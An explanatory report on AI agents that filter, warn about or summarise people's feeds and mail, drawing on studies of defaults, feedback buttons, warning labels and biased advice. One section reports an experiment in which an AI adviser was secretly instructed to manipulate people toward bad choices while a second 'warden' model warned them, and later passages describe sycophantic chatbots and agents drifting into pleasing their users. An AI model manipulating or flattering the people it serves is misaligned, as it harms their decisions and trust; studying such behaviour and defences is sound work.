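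The technology writer M.G. Siegler used to go through his whole inbox every day. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) explains that he now lets the agents Muse, Dots and Duet flag what needs a reply. At first he didn't trust them and kept checking the inbox himself. A few months later, he is comfortable giving up control because he finds the agents good at picking out what matters.

This report comes from one person, who is unusual because he tests such products for a living. Having three agents summarise the same inbox also gives him a check that most people won't have, because one agent may mention a message that another left out. But the less he looks at the inbox himself, the less he can know about what all three miss. He jokes that "my AI agent didn't flag this" will become a common excuse for not answering. By the time someone gives that excuse, the sender has already gone without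 a timely answer. He still refuses to let the agents write his replies, because he wants to know what they say in his name.

Psychologists call it "automation bias" when people accept a machine's decisions without checking them enough. With a filter, it can start from a reasonable choice. Suppose an agent handles 40 emails a day and leaves out one important message a month. A user would have to read about 1,200 emails to find that message, so it makes sense for her to stop checking. But if the agent later starts to miss one a day, perhaps after its maker changes the model, she may not notice because she no longer checks.

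When users neglect their settings, whoever chooses the defaults has a lot of power. In early 2024, Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts that a user didn't follow. People soon noticed that their settings had changed without any action on their part, according to WHYY's *Meta is limiting how much political content users see*. KQED explained that to undo the change, a user had to open the settings menu from her profile, find "Content preferences", open "Political content" and select "Don't limit political content".

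In January 2025, Meta began recommending political content again on Instagram and Threads. The head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around such content, according to Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all*. Users could choose to see less, more or a "standard" amount, which became the default. A person who never opened the menu would have had fewer political recommendations in 2024 and more in 2025. The number of people who changed the setting would show how much the default mattered, but it doesn't seem to be public.

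Data from Firefox gives a rough measure of how often people accept a default. When users made an exception for a site with an identity problem, the box for remembering the exception was already ticked. Users unticked it 21% of the time. The other 79% is an upper limit on how often they neglected the box, because it includes users who wanted it ticked.

People also say they want personal filters more often than they set them up. In a survey of 983 American adults cited in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, 52.4% preferred a personal setting to the platform's own moderation for hate speech. Yet most of the people Heung and colleagues interviewed had never used a word filter, although all of them had blocked somebody because of online abuse. British participants in research for Ofcom liked the idea of filtering tools, but many didn't know about existing ones or doubted they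 worked.

### Do the buttons do what they say?

Some of those doubts are justified. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers. Its browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. The button sent YouTube one of four signals that users can normally send themselves, except in a randomly chosen control group, where it did nothing. Mozilla compared the groups to estimate how many recommendations of similar videos each signal prevented.

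| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes a person who rejected a video about what eating cookie dough every week did to a grandmother's bones. Similar medical horror stories were still appearing three months later. Engadget reported that some people went further to escape such recommendations, including by watching videos while logged out.

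The 43% is weaker evidence against "Don't recommend channel" than it seems, because the button is only supposed to stop videos from one channel. It could do that every time and still let through dozens of similar videos from other channels. "Not interested" isn't limited to one channel, so the same explanation doesn't apply to it. Mozilla recommended labeling buttons with what they will do, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", so that people can choose the one they need.

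TikTok's "Not interested" button works better but is hard to find. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created accounts that showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts to compare different actions from the same starting point. On some copies they skipped videos on the topic, and on others they watched the videos and pressed "Not interested". Both actions reduced the number of such videos, and the button usually reduced it more. But users have to press and hold on a video or open the "Share" menu to find the button.

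Some of the copies then started watching videos on the topic again, and many soon had feeds full of it. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with betting. It can be the right result, since someone who tired of fitness videos in January may want them back in March. But for a person recovering from an eating disorder, a few videos watched late at night could undo weeks of saying no. TikTok can't distinguish these two people by what they watch. An agent with a written rule doesn't have to guess, as long as it follows the rule until the user changes it.

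Official audits may not catch weak controls. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to have their systems audited, including the options that let users adjust recommendations. The accountancy firm EY changed YouTube's options, compared the recommendations before and after, and concluded that the options influenced them. A button that prevented 11% of unwanted videos would pass that test, and a check on a single day would miss videos that return after a month. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) also criticises such audits for overlooking how people experience the controls.

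### Telling the feed what you want

Platforms have recently begun to let people describe in words what they want to see. In December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which shows a user a list of her inferred interests and lets her edit it (The National, 2026). YouTube and X have tested similar tools, according to Social Media Today. On Threads, a user can write a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of. The request is public and lasts three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026).

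Asking publicly to see less about miscarriage or gambling would reveal something private. Threads fixed this in June 2026 with "Your Algo", which accepts private requests that last one, three or seven days (Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes the public and private versions). Temporary requests suit someone avoiding spoilers until she catches up with a television series, but someone who never wants to see betting posts would have to renew her request at least once a week.

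*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes instead keeping every instruction in a log. The user could later rewrite an old instruction, or press "up" or "down" beside it if the feed had reacted too little or too much. There doesn't yet seem to be a public test of typed requests as thorough as Mozilla's test of buttons. Kaplan and colleagues' copied accounts would suit such a test, since researchers could give a request to one copy and not to another.

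Typing requests doesn't suit everyone. *Recommended Selves* (2026) notes that users often don't want to state their preferences at all. People who tried a tool described in *Bonsai* (2025) wrote quite specific requests, but some struggled to put their interests into words and wanted to point to examples instead. One was content with Twitter's "not interested" button and felt that careful clicking had already produced a good feed. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 people said they marked posts as "Not interested", more than used any other direct form of feedback, although some found the platform responded slowly or not at all.

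### The work of running a filter

Setting up a filter takes effort, which some people don't want to make when they're tired or relaxing. The 24 people interviewed for *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* tried a word filter, an on-off switch and two kinds of slider on a simulated feed. One said he mostly looked at social media when he came home tired and wouldn't bother with settings. Another used it to relax at lunch and objected to doing unpaid engineering when "this is supposed to be fun". Others were willing to put in the time but wanted a proportionate improvement.

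To use a word filter, a person has to think of every slur she wants to avoid and type it in, which one interviewee found very uncomfortable. Sliders spare people the typing but are harder to understand. A man who moved one from level to level couldn't see why one insult counted as worse than another. It helped to see examples of what each level removed, but they were the kind of thing he was trying to avoid.

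Users have to keep adjusting a filter after they set it up. A disabled woman in Heung and colleagues' study said she was constantly adding new variations of the same ableist phrase. Another kept getting comments from people selling herbal cures for her illness, so she blocked the word "herbal", then worried about losing friendly comments about herbal tea. A language model should reduce this work considerably, since a user could ask it to "hide people selling cures" and still see the comments about tea. The user still has to work out what she wants and notice when the agent has misunderstood.

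Most of Heung and colleagues' participants preferred to choose which types of ableist comment to hide rather than how severe a comment had to be. One compared "mildly ableist" to asking whether someone had been only mildly punched in the face. Another found patronising remarks more draining than open hatred, because he could block someone hateful but felt he had to educate someone patronising. A severity slider would probably have hidden the hateful comments, which bothered him less.

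Participants also wanted to exempt trusted accounts, so that a disabled friend could use a reclaimed insult without disappearing from their feeds. They asked for an undo button and a way to preview what the filter would remove. Several did not want it to hide threats of violence, because these might warn them of real danger, and a woman in the other interview study who had received rape threats felt the same. An agent could hide a threat's wording and still tell the user that someone had made it. Heung and colleagues showed people designs, not a working filter, so people may use these controls less than they expect.

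### When somebody else chose the filter

Overrides are more complicated when someone else chose the user's filter. If a father blocks videos about dating and his daughter wants to watch one, blocking it follows his wishes but not hers. An error rate based only on the father's complaints would count such blocks as successes. It would also miss most of the mistakes that neither of them wanted, because the daughter is the one who runs into them.

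Making a child ask for permission doesn't fully solve the problem. If a school accepts unblocking requests only through a teacher, a pupil who needs a blocked suicide-prevention site would have to tell the teacher something very private. It would be better never to block helplines, and to let children send other requests to someone outside their family or classroom. Adults interviewed for *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* agreed on a similar exception for themselves, saying that health information and news of missing children should get through whatever a person's settings.

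Children also need to be able to make a filter stricter. Instagram's Teen Accounts limit sensitive content by default. In 2025, the campaign group Accountable Tech set up five test accounts for *Scary Feeds*, and Instagram recommended sensitive content to all five. It recommended educational content to only one. Five accounts are too few to give an error rate, and the group is a critic of such companies. But the results show that the default settings don't guarantee protection, and a child who sees something upsetting should be able to block more of it without waiting for an adult.

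Some interviewees pointed out that young children and people who struggle with technology may be unable to set up a filter, and concluded that the platform must provide safe defaults. That is reasonable, but a default suited to a seven-year-old will be wrong for a fifteen-year-old. An older child should at least be able to see that the filter has hidden something and ask for another decision.

### What makes an override useful

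A user can't correct a decision she doesn't know about. A cover with an undo button, like MAP-V's, shows her that the filter has acted, but dozens of covers a day would tire her the way browser warnings do. For mail and minor annoyances, a single line such as "12 items hidden today, 2 uncertain" could be enough.

The user also needs to see why a post was hidden without having to look for the reason. Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of identity warnings. But Chrome also briefly described the error in the warning itself, and people's decisions there varied a good deal with the type of error. Firefox didn't show the type of error until a later box, where it made little difference. The cover on a hidden post should therefore include a reason such as "Hidden by your rule on insults: quotes an insult someone else made". The user could then recognise the mistake without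 opening the post, and would know which rule to change.

Finally, a user's correction has to last and cover what she meant. When she restores a friend's message, the agent could show only that message, trust that friend from now on, or stop hiding quoted insults from anyone. It should ask which she intends when the difference matters, and keep her answer in a list she can read and edit. Lasting exceptions should also be narrow. An exception for the friend's language should leave scam checks in place, in case someone else takes over the friend's account.

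## Is it safer for an agent to warn than to hide?

If an agent hides nothing and only warns its user about doubtful items, she has fewer of its decisions to overrule. She can read each item and judge the warning for herself. But a warning protects her only if she heeds it, and it can make her distrust an honest message.

Suppose a woman gets a text from an unknown number: "Hi Mum, I broke my phone. Can you send £600 for the rent today?" It is probably a scam, but it might be from her daughter. The table compares five things the agent could do.

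| Action | What the mother can still find out | Cost if her daughter sent it | Cost if a scammer sent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Nothing, unless the agent keeps a log and she reads it | Her daughter gets no money and no answer | None |
| Cover it | That a text came and why the agent covered it, and the text itself if she opens it | A delay, or no answer if she never opens it | She may open it and pay |
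| Move it down | The whole text, if she scrolls that far | She may read it too late | She may find it and pay, with no warning |
| Summarise it | Only what the agent wrote, unless she opens the original | The summary may leave out the deadline | "Your daughter needs £600" may sound more believable than the text did |
| Show it with a warning | Everything, including the agent's doubts | She may hesitate, or suspect her daughter | She may ignore the warning and pay |

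Suppose a mother gets a text from an unknown number that claims to be from her daughter, and her agent suspects a scam. Removing the text is the best option if the agent is right and the worst if it is wrong, because then neither mother nor daughter learns what happened. Moving the text down suits dull messages better than dangerous ones, since the mother can't tell from its position what is wrong with it. If the agent shows the text with a warning, a mistake usually does little harm, because she can call her daughter's old number and check in a minute.

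### A second model that can only advise

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings protect people from an AI system that is trying to manipulate them. They recruited 120 people online, and each person made four decisions, discussing each one with an AI adviser. The adviser was honest in two of the conversations, chosen at random, and in the other two it had secret instructions to steer the person towards a bad choice.

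Some participants also had a "warden", a second language model that read the conversation. After each message from the adviser, the warden either sent nothing or sent the participant a private note of two or three sentences, giving a risk level and one suggested action. It couldn't block or change the adviser's messages, or see the adviser's private reasoning. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash that did the steering.

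Participants made the choice the steering adviser wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Both figures probably include some people who would have made that choice anyway, so the 35-percentage-point drop is more informative than either figure. When the adviser was honest, the warden reduced good outcomes, such as hiring the stronger candidate, by an average of 8.6 points.

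| Decision | What the steering adviser wanted | Fall in its success with a warden | Effect of the warden when the adviser was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 points | It mistook discussion of trade-offs for steering |
| Investing in one of three funds | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | It encouraged some people to be too cautious |
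| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Access to the whole home folder | 39 points | People offered single files instead of a folder |
| Choosing a plan to present to a board | The riskier plan | 38 points | People chose the better plan more often |

The hiring effect was the only one of the four that was not statistically significant, which means chance could plausibly explain it. In each scenario, only about 30 people per group faced a steering adviser, so the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

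The hiring task also shows why false alarms are hard to avoid. In one honest conversation, the warden told a participant that the adviser was "introducing new doubts about your chosen candidate" as soon as the participant had stated a preference. A good adviser should raise doubts if the candidate has weaknesses. In the investment task, some participants already wanted to avoid the worst result. When the honest adviser recommended the fund with the best average return, the warden called this possible manipulation and made them more cautious.

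Whether a warden helps overall depends on how many advisers are dishonest. If a share *s* of them are steering people, the warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes when

35.0*s* > 8.6(1 − *s*),

which is true when *s* is above about 20%. Most people's advisers are presumably more honest than that. But the two kinds of mistake don't cost the same. Someone who offers a coding assistant three files instead of a folder loses a little time, while someone who opens every personal file to a hostile program could lose a great deal. A warden for everyday use should probably send fewer notes than this one did and keep them for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

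The content of the notes seems to matter. Wachowiak and colleagues also simulated thousands of conversations with language models in place of people. The steering adviser's success was 23 points lower when the warden explained its suspicions than when it sent only a fixed notice of risk. The models followed the warden's advice more closely than people did, so this figure may not carry over to people.

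A general warning did much less in a larger trial. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less, but were about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. Unlike the warden's notes, the banner never pointed to a particular message or suggested what to do. People may also find it harder to discount flattery than bad investment advice, so the banner's wording may not explain the whole difference.

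### Trusting a biased warden

Participants who had a warden rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average. They answered before the researchers explained the experiment, so they had no reliable way to know how often the warden had been right. Their trust must have depended largely on how convincing its notes sounded.

The same trust would let a biased warden sway its user. Suppose a warden is quicker to suspect appeals from Muslim charities than from Christian ones. It hides nothing, so a count of wrongly hidden items would show no viewpoint skew. But its user would give less to Muslim charities, each time because of a warning that seemed reasonable. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden might be more suspicious of certain groups or values, though they didn't test for it. Their study did show that false alarms can change what people decide.

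*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect with an older model. The model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites research in which malicious labels also made authentic content seem less credible.

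Biased warnings are at least easier to discover than biased hiding, because the user can see both the message and the warning. She could change the charity's name and check whether the warning changes, but she would first need a reason to suspect the warden.

### What warning labels do

Most research on warnings concerns labels on false news. Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed this work in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* and concluded that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. How much they help depends on their design and the content, but they generally work across party lines. Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and reached the conclusion in their title, *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, they suggest that someone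 may believe a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general.

Warning labels have not worked in every trial. Bingbing Zhang of the University of Iowa tested two kinds of Twitter label on misinformation about immigration and found no direct effect on whether people believed it or intended to share it.

Warnings vary in effect partly because of their wording. According to the research review in *Is Explanation the Cure?* (2023), specific labels such as "rated false" work better than vague ones such as "disputed", though the effect generally fades with time. A general warning that some news may be false can also make people doubt true headlines, as *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) reports. An agent should therefore say what is wrong with a particular message instead of putting "be careful" on everything from strangers.

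Labels that describe how something was made can mislead in the same way. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), 7,579 Americans saw posts with misleading AI-generated images. Every label reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the posts. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that an "AI-generated" label lowered people's ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts. An agent that used this label to warn of deception would penalise honest writers who use AI.

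### Does a missing label make an item more believable?

Labels also affect unlabeled items. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels, while another saw a "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines.

| Headline | Would share, no labels in use | Would share, some false headlines labelled |
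|---|---|---|
| False, with a label | – | 16.1% |
| False, without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, without a label | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The stamp cut sharing of the labelled headlines by nearly half, but people became more willing to share false headlines without a stamp. They seem to have assumed that unlabelled headlines had been checked, even though the researchers had told them that some had not. Both effects were much smaller in an earlier experiment with 5,271 people, which used a less noticeable "disputed" label.

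On these figures, labelling fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase their total sharing. Labels prevent 13.7 shares per 100 labelled false headlines but add 6.4 per 100 unlabelled ones. This assumes the effects stay the same size, but they would probably shrink. Participants knew that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines, and readers who expected fewer checks would have less reason to trust an unlabelled headline.

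A filtering agent reads everything, so its user is partly right to trust what it lets through without a warning. The agent from the first example misses only 5 of a day's 50 unwanted items, so about 0.5% of what it leaves unflagged is unwanted, compared with 5% of all incoming items. If senders then learn to evade it and it flags only 10 of the 50, the share rises to about 4%, close to the 5% the user would face without an agent. The user may still trust unflagged messages as much as before, though they will include scams designed to evade the agent.

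Pennycook and colleagues found that when they also stamped "TRUE" on verified headlines, people no longer found unlabelled ones more believable. An agent can rarely verify that a message is true, but it can label messages "checked, nothing found" or "not checked", using the second label when, for example, it can't open an attachment.

### When the summary is wrong

A summary can fail even when the agent is right to show the item. Errors are usually counted in a way that makes this a success, because the user wanted the item and got it, even though the user now believes something its author never wrote.

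In December 2024, an AI feature on Apple's iPhones sent some people a false alert, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione was accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Willison (2024) noted that the feature also turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reported that another alert said Luke Littler had won the world darts final before he had played it.

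Apple first promised to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. After further criticism, it suspended them for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. It kept them for other apps but put them in italics. A reader can see from the italics that a summary might be wrong, but she has to open the original to find out whether it is. Willison concluded that nobody should let a language model summarise headlines without human review. A news organisation could follow that advice, but an agent that summarises private mail has no editor to check its work.

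*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a later and larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how four AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was sourcing (31% of answers), such as a claim that the cited source didn't support, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

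The 45% isn't an error rate for an agent's summaries, because the assistants had to find sources and answer a question, while an agent that summarises an email already has the text. The accuracy figure is more relevant than the sourcing figure, but it comes from free products of mid-2025. Still, the assistants did worst on subjects that a morning briefing often covers, such as fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the World Cup.

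Newer tests are more encouraging about false claims than about context. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Those summaries are short and people read them without asking for them, so they are probably closer to an agent's briefing than a chatbot's full answer is.

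In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes chatbots that got their facts right but lent conspiracy theories some legitimacy by leaving out context. The British charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots repeatedly over ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but others gave outdated figures or presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Summaries are especially prone to that last mistake because qualifications are easy to cut.

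Readers are unlikely to catch many of these errors. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. An agent could reduce the risk by copying names, dates, sums of money and deadlines exactly, and by quoting the first line of a short message instead of rewriting it.

### Which harms a warning can prevent

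A warning works best when the harm depends on something the user does later. A scam succeeds only if she pays, and a false story spreads only if she passes it on, so a specific warning can reach her in time. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason* (2025) describes a system that warns people about suspicious messages. The design deliberately allows extra false alarms because, according to the paper, lost money is often impossible to recover. Extra false alarms are easier to defend when the system warns than when it removes messages, because the user can still see an honest message that was wrongly flagged.

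Even then, the user has to be able to act on the warning. For Gwern's great-aunt, a note saying "this may be a scam" would have left her with a decision she no longer trusted herself to make.

A warning beside a picture of a mutilated body comes too late, because seeing the picture does the harm. The trials of image labels measured belief and engagement, not distress, and someone who learns that such a picture is fake may find it just as hard to forget. The agent has to cover or remove the picture. Mistakes are easy to correct when the picture is only covered, but most people in experiments wanted to look underneath, so removal is safer for someone who has firmly decided never to see such images.

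Warnings also do little to reduce how much unwanted material a user sees. A woman who gets 200 insults a day still has to scroll past all 200 if the agent only labels them. A man who is trying to stop gambling already recognizes a betting offer, so labeling it doesn't help him. He needs the agent to hide the offers and keep a log of what it hid, so that when he is less tempted to gamble he can check whether it also hid a letter from his bank.

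## Does delegated filtering narrow what people know?

An information diet is the range of sources, subjects and opinions a person meets over time. A filtering agent can narrow it even if its user would approve of every decision the agent made. Suppose she wants to see only articles worth her time, and the agent hides dozens that would each have taught her almost nothing. Together, those articles might have changed her mind. A count of wrongly hidden items misses this loss, because she wouldn't have considered it a mistake to hide any one of the articles.

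### Why a like-minded adviser can be the better choice

Long before filtering agents existed, political scientists and economists studied a version of this problem by asking whose advice a busy person should take. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) showed that someone who cares only about deciding well should sometimes choose advice that leans towards what she already believes. This holds even if biased advice is neither cheaper nor more pleasant to hear.

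Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a planned bypass will cut traffic in her town (view A) and a 30% chance that it won't (view B). She has time to consult only one of two advisers. The first leans towards A. He always says "A" when A is true, but says "B" only half the time when B is true. The second is equally biased towards B.

| Adviser | What he says | Chance that he says it | Her belief in A afterwards | Her decision |
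|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards A | "A" | 85% | 82% | A |
| Leans towards A | "B" | 15% | 0% | B |
| Leans towards B | "A" | 35% | 100% | A |
| Leans towards B | "B" | 65% | 54% | A |

If she asks the adviser who leans towards A, she decides correctly 85% of the time. If she asks the one who leans towards B, she chooses A whatever he says, so she is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had asked nobody. She ignores him because she can't tell whether he has a good reason for saying "B" or is just repeating his usual opinion, whereas the adviser who leans towards A must have a reason to say "B". *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the same idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader about a bad plan.

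A contrary adviser is still worth asking if he is reliable enough. Let *p* be the reader's belief in her own view, and let an adviser's error rate be the chance that he gives his favourite answer when it is false. In the model that Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, tested, she should choose the contrary adviser only if

contrary adviser's error rate < like-minded adviser's error rate × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

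If *p* is 70% and the like-minded adviser errs half the time, the contrary adviser's error rate would have to be below about 21%.

Montanari and Nunnari asked 201 Americans to guess the colour of a ball after consulting one of two biased experts. When the experts were equally reliable, people chose the one biased towards the likelier colour in 66% to 70% of decisions, as the theory recommends. When the expert biased towards the less likely colour was more reliable, people chose the other expert only 24% of the time, even in a version where he was still the better choice. They seem to have followed the simpler rule of asking whoever made fewer mistakes. That is mildly reassuring, though people may choose differently on subjects they have strong feelings about.

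Like-minded advice becomes a problem over time. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, starts from the fact that only strong evidence will change a strongly held belief. A person with such a belief has little use for an adviser who recommends the alternative on weak evidence, so she prefers like-minded advisers. Most of what they tell her confirms her view. If information is costly, a mistaken belief can last forever.

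In the bypass example, asking the like-minded adviser raises the reader's chance of deciding correctly from 70% to 85%. If he says "A", her belief in A rises to 82%, and asking a second adviser of the same kind would raise her chance of deciding correctly by only about 9 percentage points. If that isn't worth the effort, she stops asking. In that case, when B is true, there is a 50% chance that the first adviser says "A" and she stops with a stronger belief in the wrong answer.

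### When weak evidence never adds up

An agent can do something similar by trying to save its user time. Suppose it shows the reader an item about the bypass only if that item alone would change her verdict. This sounds sensible, since an article that wouldn't change her verdict seems a poor reason to interrupt her.

Three independent items then arrive. One is a traffic count from a nearby town, another is an engineer's letter, and the last is a delay in a similar project. Each is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if B is true as if A is true. After reading *k* of them, her odds on B should be

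(0.3 / 0.7) × 1.5*ᵏ*.

| Items she reads | Odds on B | Belief in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 30% |
| One | 0.64 | 39% |
| Two | 0.96 | 49% |
| Three | 1.45 | 59% |

One item would raise her belief in B to only 39%, so the agent drops it. She hasn't seen it, so her belief is still 30% when the next item arrives, and the agent drops that one for the same reason. It could drop thirty items this way, even though reading the first three together would have changed her mind.

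This works only if the items are independent. Three articles based on the same press release are worth little more than one, so an agent helps its user by dropping the repeats. But an agent that judges each item separately can fail to distinguish weak independent evidence from repetition.

A reader who allows for what the agent dropped can correct part of the error. Suppose she knows that the agent shows her everything in favour of A and drops only weak items in favour of B. She could then infer from the note "3 items hidden" that three items favoured B, but not how strongly. If she guessed that each was 1.2 times as likely under B, she would raise her belief in B to about 43%, which is closer to 59% but still below 50%. If the agent drops weak items on both sides, she can't infer from the number alone which side they favoured.

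### Do readers allow for what they can't see?

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people make this kind of correction. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

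In one round, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, which brings the estimate down to 110. A comparison group saw "70" in place of each missing number and guessed 109.8 on average. The people who had to remember the missing numbers on their own guessed 119.4, nearly halfway from 110 to the 130 they would get by averaging only the numbers they saw.

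Of 224 participants in three versions of the task, about a third answered roughly as they should have, while nearly a quarter ignored the missing numbers completely. Telling participants the right answer after each round did not improve their answers, but a short on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half. This suggests that many people could do the sum but hadn't thought to.

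Calford and Chakraborty (2022) report a more encouraging result in *The Value of and Demand for Diverse News Sources*. In their experiment, 63% of people gave unbiased answers despite receiving biased information, and the rest corrected for the bias either too little or too much. People can evidently handle slanted information when the task is simple and they know how the information is slanted.

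The user of a filtering agent has a harder task than the participants in either experiment, because she rarely knows exactly how the agent chooses and would have to correct for its choices on every subject she reads about. But an agent could easily copy Enke's reminder. A line such as "9 articles about the bypass hidden this month, 7 of them critical" would remind her that articles are missing and show which view most of them took.

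### How a filter can narrow a diet

Scattered mistakes do little to narrow what a person knows. If an agent wrongly hides 5% of posts at random, and four posts in its user's feed cover a big story, the chance that she misses all four is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. But if the agent has misunderstood a rule, it may hide all four for the same reason. Narrowing therefore comes mainly from rules and errors that affect a whole subject or point of view.

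A filtering rule can stay in force after the user's reason for it has passed. A woman whose mother is dying might tell her agent to hide news about hospitals. A year later she would want to know that her local emergency department is closing, but the rule still applies and nothing reminds her of it. An agent that interprets the rule too broadly makes this worse, because it might also hide stories about nurses' pay, a new vaccine or the politician who runs the health service. PRISM's thresholds fall easily and seldom rise again, which shows how a filter that learns from complaints could drift in the same direction without any written rule.

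An agent may also learn to please its user. Joshi (2024) warns in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* of a "filter bubble of one", in which an assistant built to be agreeable avoids ideas that might challenge its user. New ideas take effort to understand, and Joshi points out that a company may not profit from making its customers uncomfortable. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a user gives slightly lower ratings to articles that annoy her, an agent trained on her ratings will gradually stop sending them, including the ones she would have been glad to have read.

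*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent that takes the shortest route to an answer, even a correct one, removes the chance discoveries a user would often make by searching herself. The agent may also decide on her behalf that something is too complex or distressing. The wording of her request can also narrow what she sees. If she says "find me articles on why the bypass will fail", an obedient agent will leave out the articles on why it might succeed.

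The platform could then reinforce the agent's choices by learning from what the user still sees. Philipose expects this to happen with Bouncer and X, and counts it as a benefit. The best available evidence doesn't support the idea, at least for abusive posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from some users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The platforms kept sending those users posts that were, on average, as toxic as those sent to everybody else. In a later trial on Facebook, X and Reddit, 8.6% of the posts sent to filtered users were toxic, compared with 7.8% for the others, a difference that chance could explain. But both trials filtered posts by tone, and a platform might respond more when someone stops seeing a whole subject, or when the filtering continues for years.

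### What the feed experiments found

The closest evidence on whether a filter changes what people think comes from experiments that altered ordinary social media feeds. In the largest project, a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one. According to Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, this considerably changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

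Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the amount of content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite the experiment's finding that people spent as much time on Facebook as before, which suggests that users didn't much miss the like-minded content or avoid what they saw instead. Gauthier and colleagues add that other studies of Meta's platforms found no effect on attitudes either, although like-minded content was common there.

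Gauthier and colleagues' own experiment on X complicates the conclusion those results seem to support, that feeds matter little for opinion. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. The table covers participants who were already using the chronological feed before the experiment.

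| After about seven weeks | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities that matched Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

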